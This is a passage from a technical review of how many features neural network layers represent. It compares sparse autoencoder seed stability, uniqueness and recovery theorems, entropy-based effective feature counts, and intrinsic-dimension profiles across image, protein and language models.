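When a latent has no match in another SAE, the other SAE may still describe the same part of the activations with different directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found good evidence that this often happens. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the seed, and measured how often each latent in one dictionary reappeared in the others. About half of the latents were stable (reappearing at least 95% of the time), and about a tenth were unstable (at most 5%).

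Unstable latents were active less often than stable ones and mostly responded to spellings, such as words beginning with "Tro". Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones still damaged the reconstruction much less. Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared across seeds, but as a group they were concentrated in a region with fewer effective dimensions, which was similar for every seed. The main directions of one dictionary's unstable latents also approximated another dictionary's unstable latents well.

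To see how real features could fail to recur across dictionaries, Gerasimov and colleagues made synthetic activations from 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although different SAEs still recovered roughly the same plane. Someone counting only stable latents would miss these 20 real features. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent in a language model has this cause.

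Stability distinguished a trained network from a random one, which description scores had failed to do. In SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents collapsed. But stability also depends on the type of SAE, so researchers could report very different amounts of agreement for the same layer. With older ReLU SAEs at a similar sparsity, 81% of latents were stable and fewer than 1% were unstable, though reconstruction was worse.

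All of these comparisons rely on the directions of latents, but two latents with the same direction can respond to different inputs, and then they aren't usefully the same feature. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether matched latents have the same effect in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed one latent's contribution at a layer, ran the rest of the model and recorded the change in output, then repeated this with the matched latent from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

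At DINOv2's layer 6, 12% of pairs passed, compared with 41% at SigLIP's layer 11 and 70% at DINOv2's layer 11, where the dictionary was half the size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches, so the passes were not due to chance. But at DINOv2's layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder similarities were both above 0.7 still failed.

A formula in the paper helps to explain the failures. For the vectors that two latents add at the layer itself, the relative squared difference is

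$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of their directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of their activations across inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall activation sizes. Even with the best possible $r$, this is at least $1 - (c\rho)^2$. Two latents with $c = 0.7$ therefore differ by at least 0.51, even if they are always active together. To get the difference down to 0.25, $c$ must be at least 0.87. Li found that the difference at the layer correctly predicted nearly all of the results at the output, so the usual threshold of 0.7 is too loose if a match is supposed to mean the same effect.

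### When a dictionary is unique

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that a single true list of features can exist even when SAEs recover only part of it, so seed dependence does not rule out such a list.

They start from an exact version of the linear representation hypothesis. Every activation is a sum of feature directions with values of zero or more, and at most $k$ values are nonzero. Two further conditions make the features recoverable:

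- **Distinct combinations.** The directions must be different enough that two different sets of $k$ active features never give the same activation, or nearly the same one.
- **Rich combinations.** Every set of $k$ features must occur together, with values that vary freely. More precisely, the values for a set must not all lie in a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces.

Suppose a dictionary reconstructs every activation exactly, keeps its own combinations distinct, and has $D$ latents with at most $k'$ active at once. Peng and colleagues prove that $k'$ is at least $k$, and at least $2k$ if $D$ is smaller than $M$. They also prove that if $D = M$ and $k' = k$, the dictionary is the true one, apart from the order of its latents.

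This defines $M$ precisely as the size of the smallest exact dictionary with fewer than $2k$ active latents. Larger exact dictionaries also exist, since adding a latent that never activates produces one.

The hard part of the proof is showing that $D$ must be at least $M$ when $k'$ is below $2k$. Each true direction is a combination of a few latents in the alternative dictionary. Peng and colleagues show that the directions in any group together use at least as many latents as there are directions in the group. Hall's theorem, a result about pairing up two sets, then implies that each direction can be matched to a different latent that it uses.

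The earlier example with languages, topics and tones doesn't contradict this, because the example isn't rich. It had exact dictionaries of 30, 110 and 1,000 latents, with three, two and one active respectively, but each property was always at full strength. A given combination therefore always produced the same activation, and one latent could represent it. If the three strengths varied independently, each combination would fill a three-dimensional region, which one or two latents at a time couldn't reproduce.

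The uniqueness theorem concerns dictionaries that reconstruct everything. For smaller ones, Peng and colleagues prove a recovery theorem, which guarantees that an SAE with the correct $k$ and nearly the lowest possible error learns the most frequent features. If feature $i$ is active on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs, with the most common features first, the SAE recovers it whenever

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > D} p_j$$

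where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $D$ or $M$. The sum is the total frequency of the features that don't fit in the dictionary. As $D$ grows, the sum shrinks and the guarantee covers more features. Dictionaries of different sizes should therefore share the common features, and so should dictionaries trained on different data if the same features are common in both.

The theorem's guarantee is weak in practice. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-1.5}$, the number of features it covers grows as $D^{1/3}$, where $D$ is the number of latents in the dictionary. Ignoring constants, that is about 50 features for a dictionary with 131,072 latents. If frequencies follow Zipf's law, as the tests of named concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet suggested, the theorem gives no such growth. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recovered a much larger share of the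 features in simulations, and they suspect that a stronger theorem is possible.

### Do real layers meet the conditions?

The richness condition can't hold exactly for any finite collection of text, because finitely many activations always lie on finitely many lines, so it has to be an idealisation about what the layer could represent. Even then, a million features have about $10^{235}$ combinations of 50, and many of those can't occur, such as those that include a feature for dogs but not the one for animals.

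Peng and colleagues have a separate theorem for hierarchies with a parent feature and two children, such as "pet", "dog" and "cat". Under similar conditions, a large enough SAE learns a latent for each of the three features that is active on the same inputs as that feature. It doesn't necessarily learn the features' directions, because part of the parent's direction can move into or out of a child's without changing the reconstruction. The theorem therefore allows a count of the features in a hierarchy, but comparing directions between dictionaries could miss genuine matches.

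The nonlinear error and the curved arrangements of concepts described earlier make linearity doubtful for at least part of what a layer represents. Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary features can produce a curve if their values change together, and they found small groups of latents that trace out dates and colours. That explanation is consistent with linearity but weakens the case for richness, because values tied to a curve can't vary freely.

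Features that share a small subspace also violate the theorem's condition that different combinations of features give different activations. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so different combinations of them can give the same activation. Gerasimov and colleagues put 20 features in a plane, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a unique solution for those features. The SAEs didn't find a unique solution for them either.

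The sparsity condition is easier to accept, but the recovery theorem assumes that every input has the same number of active features, which isn't true of real inputs. The SAE's $k$ also has to be right, although Peng and colleagues found in simulations that it can be off by some amount. If $k$ is too low, the mixed latents that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso described might also recur across dictionaries.

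### Agreement between dictionaries of text embeddings

Real layers meet the conditions only approximately at best, so the theory needs testing on real data. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into a single vector of 3,072 or 4,096 numbers. They used 90 million texts and nine dictionary sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents.

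In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73% of latent directions for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Matching latents by when they were active, rather than by direction, gave 60% and 66%. More common latents were more likely to have matches, as the theory predicts.

This is much more agreement than the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for Llama 3 8B, but the two results are compatible. A dictionary with 4,096 latents contains mostly common features, while one with 131,072 has many more rare ones. Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement fell as dictionaries grew. Their standard was also stricter, because it required both encoder and decoder directions to match.

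Peng and colleagues next trained 16,384-latent SAEs on five selections of the data. Between 26% and 59% of the SAEs' directions matched across pairs of selections. The baseline was principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions with the most variance. Usually about 1% of its directions matched, and never more than 15%. One selection contained all of the data and so overlapped with the others, which probably raised agreement for some pairs. But the baseline used the same selections, so overlap alone can't explain the difference.

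The theory also predicts that broad features lost through splitting return once the dictionary is large enough. Peng and colleagues tested this with known hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. On average, SAEs recovered every level of each hierarchy best at the two largest sizes. Among inputs beginning with "a", one latent in the 512-latent Gemini dictionary covered at least 88% of each of four groups ("ab", "ah", "ap" and "as"). At 2,048 latents, the closest equivalent covered all of the "ah" group but only 24% to 39% of each of the others, which had latents of their own. At 131,072 latents, one latent again covered most of every group (at least 93%), and the groups also had separate latents.

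Peng and colleagues increased $k$ along with dictionary size, using 32 for the smallest dictionaries, 64 for the middle ones and 128 for the two largest. When they gave the smaller dictionaries the larger $k$, the "a" latent no longer disappeared and then returned. They infer that feature splitting may come mainly from a $k$ that is too low. If so, some splitting in public SAEs is avoidable. The experiment doesn't show that a larger dictionary causes broad features to return.

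These results give some support to the idea that SAEs find a common core of features. They are weaker evidence of how many features lie outside that core, because the dictionary size still limited how many latents the SAEs found.

### From agreement to a count

Ecologists have a standard way to turn overlap into a total. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. Applied to SAEs, this treats two dictionaries as random samples of $D$ features from the same list. If they have a share $s$ in common, then

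$$M \approx \frac{D}{s}$$

With the figures from Paulo and Belrose, this gives about 78,000 features for the Pythia MLP and 440,000 for the Llama one.

Estimating the total number of features from the overlap between dictionaries assumes that every latent is equally likely to recur. A nine-seed experiment on Pythia contradicts this. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each other dictionary, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3%, would be missing from all eight, but about 35% were. Some latents are much more likely to recur than others, which makes the formula underestimate the total. However, latents that split a feature or pick an arbitrary direction in a shared subspace reduce the overlap without adding features, which leads to an overestimate. The estimate isn't usable because there is no way to tell which error is larger.

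Pooling every distinct latent doesn't give a reliable feature count either. The nine Pythia dictionaries have more than 100,000 latents that appear in only one of them. If the share of unmatched latents levels off above zero, each new seed will add thousands more.

Counting only the latents that recur is more cautious. The count would be a lower bound on $M$ if each recurring latent stood for a different feature, as the conditions of the recovery theorem would ensure. In a real layer, several recurring latents might belong to one feature, such as the day of the week, and others might be absorbed mixtures. The count is then a lower bound on the number of reproducible directions, which could be more or less than the number of features.

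For comparing layers, the embedding experiments are no help, because they use only each model's final output. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next test. Gerasimov and colleagues did compare layers, and reported the share of latents that were stable at each one. Multiplying that share by the dictionary size gives the number of stable latents:

| Model and layer | Stable latents, $D = 16{,}384$ | Stable latents, $D = 65{,}536$ |
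|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 5,600 | 25,400 |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 7,300 | 28,300 |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 7,900 | 28,400 |
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 6,900 | 41,500 |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 8,400 | 20,700 |
| Pythia 160M, layer 10 | 7,600 | 29,900 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 10,700 | 38,500 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 9,200 | 31,600 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 11,200 | 33,400 |

A dictionary four times larger has between 2.5 and 6 times as many stable latents, so the counts show no sign of approaching a limit. The ranking of layers by number of stable latents also changes. In Pythia, layer 7 has the most with the smaller dictionary and the fewest with the larger one. In Gemma, layer 18 has the most at one size and layer 7 at the other. Only GPT-2 keeps the same ranking, and with the larger dictionary its layers 7 and 10 have almost the same number. Using stable latents to decide which layer has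 more features therefore gives an answer that depends on the dictionary size.

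## The effective number of features measured by entropy

A count of stable latents weights a latent that is active on every page the same as one that is active once in a million tokens. Larger dictionaries keep adding rare latents, so a count that weights latents by use might level off at a smaller dictionary size. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues propose such a count, the effective number of features $F$, in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*.

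$F$ is easy to compute, but it measures how evenly the total activation is spread across an SAE's latents, which can differ between two layers with the same number of features.

### From activations to a count

To compute $F$, run many texts through the network and the SAE, and add up each latent's activation over all tokens. Dividing each sum by the grand total gives the latent's share, $p_i$. The effective number of features is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of these shares:

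$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{D} p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

$F$ is 1 if a single latent has all the activation, and $D$ if every latent has an equal share. Ecologists use the same formula to get an effective number of species from each species' share of a population.

A hundred equally active latents give $F = 100$. Now add a thousand rare latents that together take 1% of the total, leaving 99% for the original hundred. The entropy becomes

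$$0.056 + 0.99 \ln 100 + 0.01 \ln 1000 = 4.684$$

where 0.056 is the entropy of the 99-to-1 split between the groups. Its exponential is about 108, although the dictionary now has 1,100 active latents. A million rare latents sharing the same 1% would raise $F$ only to 116.

$F$ can also fall without any latent disappearing. If one of the original hundred latents grows to account for half the total activity, $F$ drops from 100 to 20.

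The frequency-ordered model from the section on error curves, where frequency falls with rank as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, shows how much this matters for estimating $M$. Suppose that a perfect SAE gives each feature its own latent, and that all features are equally strong when active. $F$ is then:

| Number of features, $M$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\alpha = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22 | 146 | 740 |
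| 1 million | 25 | 397 | 10,900 |

At $\alpha = 0.5$, multiplying the number of features $M$ by 100 raises $F$ by about a tenth. At $\alpha = 0$, which is Zipf's law, $F$ grows more with $M$, but it is still only about 1% of $M$ in a layer with a million features. Two layers with a million features each could differ in $F$ by a factor of more than 400.

### Is F the fewest neurons a layer needs?

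Bereska and colleagues interpret $F$ as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. A layer is then in superposition when $F/n$ is above 1. They base this interpretation on Shannon's source coding theorem, but that theorem is about the average number of bits needed to encode data without loss, not the number of neurons needed to avoid interference.

Shannon's source coding theorem concerns a source that emits one symbol at a time, with known probabilities. On average, no lossless code can use fewer bits per symbol than the source's entropy, and for long sequences of independent symbols, a good code gets close to that limit. The theorem gives this limit in bits and doesn't determine a number of neurons. A source with 100 equally likely symbols needs about 6.6 bits per symbol. The exponential of its entropy, measured in natural units, is 100, the number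 of symbols.

Activation shares also aren't the probabilities the theorem requires. Several latents are active on the same token, their strengths vary, and many tend to occur together. A share would be a probability if someone picked a unit of activation at random and asked which latent it came from, but the layer's output isn't a series of such picks. The description lengths in an earlier section are closer to a real coding calculation. There, Ayonrinde and colleagues can use the entropy of each latent's values, which is at most one bit for a latent that is either on or off.

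$F$ can be too low or too high as an estimate of how many neurons are needed to represent the features without interference. If each of the 1,100 latents above stands for a feature whose strength varies independently of the others, giving them all directions at right angles takes 1,100 neurons, not 108. With fewer neurons, some features must interfere, even if only rarely.

If a layer has 100 equally common features and exactly one is active on each token, always at full strength, then $F$ is 100, but two neurons are enough to represent them. The features can point in 100 different directions around a circle, and a readout for each feature, with a suitable bias and a ReLU, responds only to that feature.

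There is also a problem with using activation to measure a latent's importance. Bereska and colleagues argue that training with a sparsity penalty makes a latent's activation proportional to its contribution to reconstruction. They derive this from a formula that divides by the penalty coefficient $\lambda$. Minimising the loss they state leads to a subtraction instead. For an active latent with a direction of length 1,

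$$z_i = c_i - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

where $c_i$ is the dot product of the latent's direction with whatever part of the activation the other latents leave unexplained. Activating the latent lowers the squared error by $z_i^2 + \lambda z_i$. When $\lambda$ is small, a latent's contribution therefore grows with the square of its activation.

The effective number of features depends heavily on how the latents are weighted. For example, suppose 100 latents are active equally often, ten of them at strength 10 and the rest at strength 1. The exponential of the entropy is 100 if the shares come from how often each latent is active, 57 if they come from activation, and 16 if they come from squared activation. Source coding gives no reason to prefer weighting by activation.

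### Tests on small networks

Bereska and colleagues tested $F$ on 100 toy models like those of Elhage and colleagues, each with 20 features and 5 neurons. Each feature was 30% less important than the one before it, and sparsity ranged from very low to very high across the models. For each model, they trained an SAE with 40 latents on 10,000 activations. The values of $F$ from the SAEs had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values.

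The reference values came from the toy models' weights rather than the known list of 20 features, which is reasonable because a toy model may not store all 20 (the last is about a thousandth as important as the first). But a correlation doesn't test the scale, since a measure that always gave double the correct number would correlate just as well. All the features in each model were also equally rare, so the test left out the case that matters most in language models, where a few common features occur alongside a huge number of rare ones.

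Still, the result shows that $F$ can detect real differences through an SAE. A simpler measure, based on the sum of the squared weights, matched the reference values on the toy models' own weights but not on the SAEs' weights, where it gave 0.1 to 0.7 features per neuron compared with reference values of 1 to 4.

Bereska and colleagues next tested whether $F$ levels off as the dictionary grows. They trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on three parity tasks. In each task, the network must determine whether four particular input bits contain an odd number of ones, and three further inputs indicate which task applies. The SAEs had from 32 to 1,024 latents. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1 or more, $F$ levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01, it kept growing, which they attribute to feature splitting. At 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether.

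The plateau is encouraging, but a strong penalty doesn't always prevent this kind of growth. In the earlier example with languages, topics and tones, the three exact dictionaries have 30, 110 and 1,000 latents, and their $F$ values are 30, 76 and 1,000. If every latent's direction has length 1, the dictionaries' total activations per token are 3, 2.4 and 1.7. The sparsity penalty increases with total activation, so it is lowest for the dictionary with the largest $F$.

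The best support for reading $F$ as a number of neurons comes from transformers that carry out simple algorithms. Bereska and colleagues used Tracr, which compiles programs into transformer weights, to build a transformer that reverses a sequence. Its residual stream had 45 dimensions, but $F$ was about 12. They then compressed the stream into fewer and fewer dimensions. Once the width fell to about $F$, further compression also reduced $F$, and performance got worse and eventually collapsed. A sorting program behaved the same way, with an $F$ of about 10.

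In these two tasks, $F$ seems to match the number of dimensions the network needs. Bereska and colleagues suggest that this is because the features aren't sparse, so the network can't represent them in overlapping directions. When features aren't sparse, counting them and counting the neurons they need should give similar answers. I don't expect the match to hold in a language model, where most features are inactive on most tokens.

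### Pythia-70M by layer and site

The only language model in the paper is Pythia-70M, which has six layers and a residual stream of width 512. Bereska and colleagues computed $F$ for the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream at every layer, using 20,000 text samples. $F$ was highest at the MLPs, lower in the residual stream and lowest at the attention outputs. It rose to a peak at MLP 1 (the second MLP), fell through the middle layers, and rose again before what they call a final consolidation. They note that studies of intrinsic dimension have found a similar peak in the early to middle layers.

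The height of the peak is uncertain by almost a factor of two. In one place, the paper reports about 10,000 effective features for MLP 1, or 20 for each of its 512 dimensions. In another, it reports 5,600 effective features out of 21,000 active latents, or about 11 per dimension, and doesn't explain the difference. The discrepancy probably isn't due to too little text, because $F$ had levelled off by 20,000 samples.

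The SAEs came from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, who trained one with 32,768 latents at each site. They published each SAE's L0 and the share of its latents that were active at least once in a test batch:

| Layer | MLP: L0 | MLP: share active | Attention: L0 | Attention: share active | Residual: L0 | Residual: share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 40% | 128 | 17% | 59 | 41% |
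| 1 | 69 | 44% | 127 | 17% | 54 | 38% |
| 2 | 88 | 31% | 215 | 12% | 108 | 27% |
| 3 | 160 | 25% | 169 | 13% | 68 | 22% |
| 4 | 100 | 29% | 132 | 14% | 61 | 27% |
| 5 | 102 | 35% | 144 | 20% | 72 | 45% |

(They give the batch as 512 tokens, but it must have been larger. At five active latents per token, 512 tokens could activate at most 2,560 latents, or 8% of the dictionary, and MLP 0 has 40%.)

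The share of active latents has much the same profile as $F$. At the MLPs, it peaks at layer 1, falls until layer 3 and then rises. At the attention outputs, it is about half as high as elsewhere. So the profile of $F$ may mostly reflect how many latents are active in each SAE, with the entropy adding little information.

The number of latents an SAE uses depends on its training as well as on the layer. *Some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning* describes an earlier set of SAEs for the MLP outputs of a version of Pythia-70M, with 8,192 latents each. The share of live latents was 99.8% at layer 0, 88.7% at layer 1 and 58.7% at layer 2, which puts the peak at layer 0 rather than layer 1. This isn't decisive, because the layer 0 SAE had almost no spare latents and a larger one might have used more.

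### Do the layers have identical settings?

Bereska and colleagues recommend using $F$ only for comparisons between SAEs with identical settings. They argue that changing the settings shifts all the values but leaves the relative differences meaningful.

The Pythia SAEs appear to meet this condition. Marks and colleagues used the same dictionary size, penalty coefficient, learning rate and source of training text at every site. They also penalised the length of the error rather than its square, so making a layer's activations larger wouldn't change the balance between accuracy and sparsity.

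In the resulting SAEs, L0 still ranges from 5 to 160 across the MLPs alone, and the variance explained ranges from 85% to 99%. Similarly, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* reports one dictionary size for every layer, but L0 ranged from 5 in the first layer to 70 in the ninth SAE. As in the example of languages, topics and tones, $F$ can vary more than thirtyfold with L0 while the layer stays the same, so identical settings aren't enough to make $F$ comparable across layers.

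Training every SAE to the same L0 wouldn't solve this, because the correct $k$ may differ between layers. A more convincing comparison would check whether the ranking of layers stays the same when L0, dictionary size and random seed change. The Pythia profile has only one SAE per site. Bereska and colleagues used three random seeds, but these only reshuffled the text, so the variation between them doesn't measure how much $F$ would change if someone retrained the SAEs.

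Massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, could also distort the comparison. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models and found that a single direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle of the residual stream. In most of the models, TopK SAEs reconstructed this direction from a different group of latents with each seed. The older ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, the kind Marks and colleagues trained, largely avoided this instability.

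Even when latents are stable, a few tokens with very large activations can distort their shares of the total. Suppose $F$ is 5,000 for a layer's ordinary tokens. If one token in 128 also activates a single extra latent, at 100 times the total activation of an ordinary token, that latent accounts for 44% of all activation and $F$ falls to about 230. The effect could also vary with depth, since Delisle and Tan found that the dominant direction held much less of the variance at the last layer of Pythia-1.4B than in the middle.

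Nobody has shown that this happened in the Pythia-70M profile. It would explain why $F$ dips in the middle of the residual stream, but the share of active latents also dips there, and one very active latent can't cause that.

With a small change to the formula, the extra latent would lower $F$ less. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) calculate each latent's share separately for every token and then average the shares. In the same example, the extra latent's share would be less than 1%, and $F$ would fall only to about 4,900.

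Their results raise a different problem for any count weighted by use. Across hundreds of SAEs, the ten most frequently active latents supplied a median of 7.8% of each token's activation, and more than 30% in some SAEs. The latents with the largest average shares were also harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. $F$ therefore gives the most weight to the latents that are least likely to stand for one feature each.

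## Intrinsic dimension and how it changes with depth

Researchers calculate intrinsic dimension from the distances between a layer's activations, so unlike all the counts so far, it doesn't depend on a trained dictionary. They have measured it layer by layer in dozens of networks. It usually rises through the early layers, peaks before or around the middle, and then falls.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which activations vary around a typical point. A layer with thirty features can have the same intrinsic dimension as a layer with three million, so a peak in intrinsic dimension in the middle layers does not show that those layers represent the most features.

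### Curved data and linear measures

*Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) gives the example of a list of the world's cities by their positions in space. Each position has three coordinates, but the cities all lie on the surface of a globe, so latitude and longitude are enough to locate any of them, and the intrinsic dimension is two. A layer's activations have $n$ coordinates, where $n$ is the layer's width, and their intrinsic dimension can be anything from zero to $n$.

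Several other measures of dimension treat the data as flat. They start with principal component analysis. Let $q_j$ be the share of the total variance along its $j$th direction. One measure is the number of directions needed to reach some fraction of the variance, such as 90%. Two others need no cutoff:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j q_j \ln q_j\Big), \qquad \text{participation ratio} = \frac{1}{\sum_j q_j^2}$$

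The effective rank is the formula for $F$ from the previous section, applied to variance instead of latent activation.

Suppose a layer's activations have variance 10 along one direction and 1 along each of 90 others. They span 91 dimensions, and 81 directions account for 90% of the variance. The effective rank is 79 and the participation ratio is 53. The intrinsic dimension is 91 if the activations form a Gaussian cloud but 1 if they lie along a single curve that winds through the same space, and all four linear measures can be the same in both cases. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) notes that these measures quantify different properties and need not agree.

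### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

Most published profiles use TwoNN, an estimator that Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. It uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and its second-nearest, $r_2$.

Suppose the data have intrinsic dimension $d$ (with no subscript, unlike the feature directions $d_i$) and are spread evenly around one point. The volume of a ball of radius $r$ is then proportional to $r^d$. Once the second neighbour's distance is fixed, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius $r_2$. The share of that ball's volume within $r_1$ of the centre, $(r_1/r_2)^d$, is therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With $\mu = r_2/r_1$, this share is $\mu^{-d}$, so

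$$P(\mu \le t) = P(\mu^{-d} \ge t^{-d}) = 1 - t^{-d}$$

The density of the points has dropped out, which is the main attraction of the method. The formula also means that $\ln \mu$ has an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$. The maximum-likelihood estimate from $N$ points is one over the average:

$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \mu_i}$$

If the average of $\ln \mu$ is 0.05, the estimated dimension is 20, and the second neighbour is typically only about 5% farther away than the first. On a flat surface, which has two dimensions, the average is 0.5, and the second neighbour is typically about 65% farther away. In many dimensions, most of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so a point's nearest neighbours are all at nearly the same distance.

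Facco and colleagues get $d$ by fitting a straight line to the distribution of $\ln \mu$. With 2,500 points, they estimated 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a Swiss roll, a rolled-up two-dimensional sheet. For a 20-dimensional dataset with extreme outliers, they got 6.05. Dropping the 10% of points with the largest $\mu$ raised this estimate to 22.16 and barely affected the other two, so they made this step part of the method.

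They also tested a flat sheet with slight noise in 20 other directions. With about 1,000 points, the estimate was 2. As they added points, the distances between neighbours shrank until they were comparable to the noise, and the estimate rose. The correct answer depends on whether the noisy directions count as dimensions, and the number of points determines the scale at which the estimator measures dimension.

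### Larger neighbourhoods

To control that scale directly, *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2021) introduced Gride, which uses more distant neighbours. The usual version takes the ratio of the distance to neighbour number $2s$ and the distance to neighbour number $s$. If the density is constant, this ratio has the distribution

$$f(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d - 1)^{s-1}}{B(s,s)\,\mu^{d(2s-1)+1}}$$

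where $B$ is the beta function. For $s = 1$, this is the TwoNN distribution. For larger $s$, a computer searches for the $d$ that makes the observed ratios most likely.

Noise matters less at larger distances, but the density then has to be roughly constant all the way out to neighbour $2s$. *intRinsic* (2021), which describes a software package for these methods, also notes this stricter requirement. Researchers usually try many values of $s$ and look for a range over which the estimate stays about the same.

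### Why the dimension isn't a count of features

If the strength of each property varies independently in the earlier example with languages, topics and tones, each combination of a language, a topic and a tone fills a three-dimensional region, so the intrinsic dimension is 3. With a thousand each of languages, topics and tones, the layer would have 3,000 features instead of 30, but the intrinsic dimension would still be 3.

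The same holds for any layer in which $k$ of $M$ features are active on each token. Each set of $k$ features can only produce activations within the $k$ dimensions that their directions span. The layer's activations form many such pieces, one for each set of features that can occur together. Close enough to a typical activation, there is only one piece, so the local dimension is at most $k$, whatever $M$ is. It is less than $k$ if some of the features' values depend on each other.

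*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) discusses data made up of several separate manifolds. The local dimension at a point is the dimension of the manifold it lies on, so adding more manifolds doesn't raise it.

This argument holds only if there is enough data for a point's neighbours to come from its own piece, which is unrealistic. With 1,000 features and 50 active, there are about $9 \times 10^{84}$ possible combinations of active features. A sample of 10,000 tokens may not contain two with the same combination.

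Suppose a layer has a million features with directions nearly at right angles, and each token activates 50 of them at random, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only about one pair of tokens in 400 shares a feature, so a token's nearest neighbours are mostly the tokens with the weakest activations. The distribution of distances implies a TwoNN estimate of about 120 from 10,000 tokens, more than twice the true local dimension of 50. A billion features would give nearly the same estimate, because tokens already share almost no features when there are a million. With too little data, the estimate is therefore a poor measure of both $k$ and $M$.

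Intrinsic dimension is neither an upper nor a lower limit on $M$. If every language, topic and tone in the example is either absent or at full strength, the layer has only 1,000 possible activations. These are isolated points with an intrinsic dimension of zero, although the layer still represents 30 features. A single feature can also add several intrinsic dimensions. A colour feature that varied in hue, saturation and brightness could add three. The circle for days of the week mentioned earlier adds only one, although it needs a two-dimensional plane.

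### Profiles in image and protein models

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) published the first well-known depth profiles in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*. They studied AlexNet, VGG and ResNet image classifiers trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. According to *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), they applied TwoNN to 3,500 of the training images. The dimension rose in the early layers, then fell progressively towards the output, where it was between 13 and 24. Classifiers with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer tended to be more accurate.

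Ansuini and colleagues didn't find this pattern in untrained networks or in networks trained on random labels, so it isn't just a consequence of the architecture. They also couldn't reproduce it with linear measures such as principal component analysis.

How the dimension changes with depth also depends on the data. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) compares copies of ResNet152 trained on different datasets. The copy trained on ImageNet had the hump, but in the copy trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, the dimension was much lower and almost constant from layer to layer.

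Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) extended the measurements to transformers in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*. They studied ESM-2, which models protein sequences, and Image GPT, which predicts images one pixel colour at a time. They averaged each layer's activations over the sequence, so each protein or image became one point, and applied TwoNN to about 25,000 proteins and 90,000 images.

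| Model | Parameters | Peak dimension | Dimension after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 35 million | 20 | 5 to 7 |
| ESM-2 | 650 million | 25 | 5 to 7 |
| ESM-2 | 3 billion | 32 | 5 to 7 |
| Image GPT | 76 million | 25 | no minimum between peaks |
| Image GPT | 455 million | 28 | 22 |
| Image GPT | 1.4 billion | 32 | 22 |

In ESM-2, intrinsic dimension peaked in the first third of the network. It then fell, stayed low for most of the remaining layers, and rose again near the output. In the two larger Image GPT models, it reached its minimum at a relative depth (a layer's position divided by the number of layers) of about 0.4, then rose to a second, shallower peak. In the largest Image GPT, the dimension was flat across layers before training.

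The low values after the peak are a reason not to equate intrinsic dimension with the number of features. Valeriani and colleagues found that these low-dimensional layers had the most useful information about what an image shows or which distant relatives a protein has. In the largest ESM-2 model, the intrinsic dimension fell from 32 to about 6 while this information became easier to read.

### Profiles in language models

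The main study of language models is *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, by Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024). They studied five models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters (OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral), all with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The inputs were 20-token pieces of books, web text and Wikipedia, in groups of 10,000. They took the residual stream at the last token of each piece, the only position with access to the whole text, and estimated the dimension with Gride.

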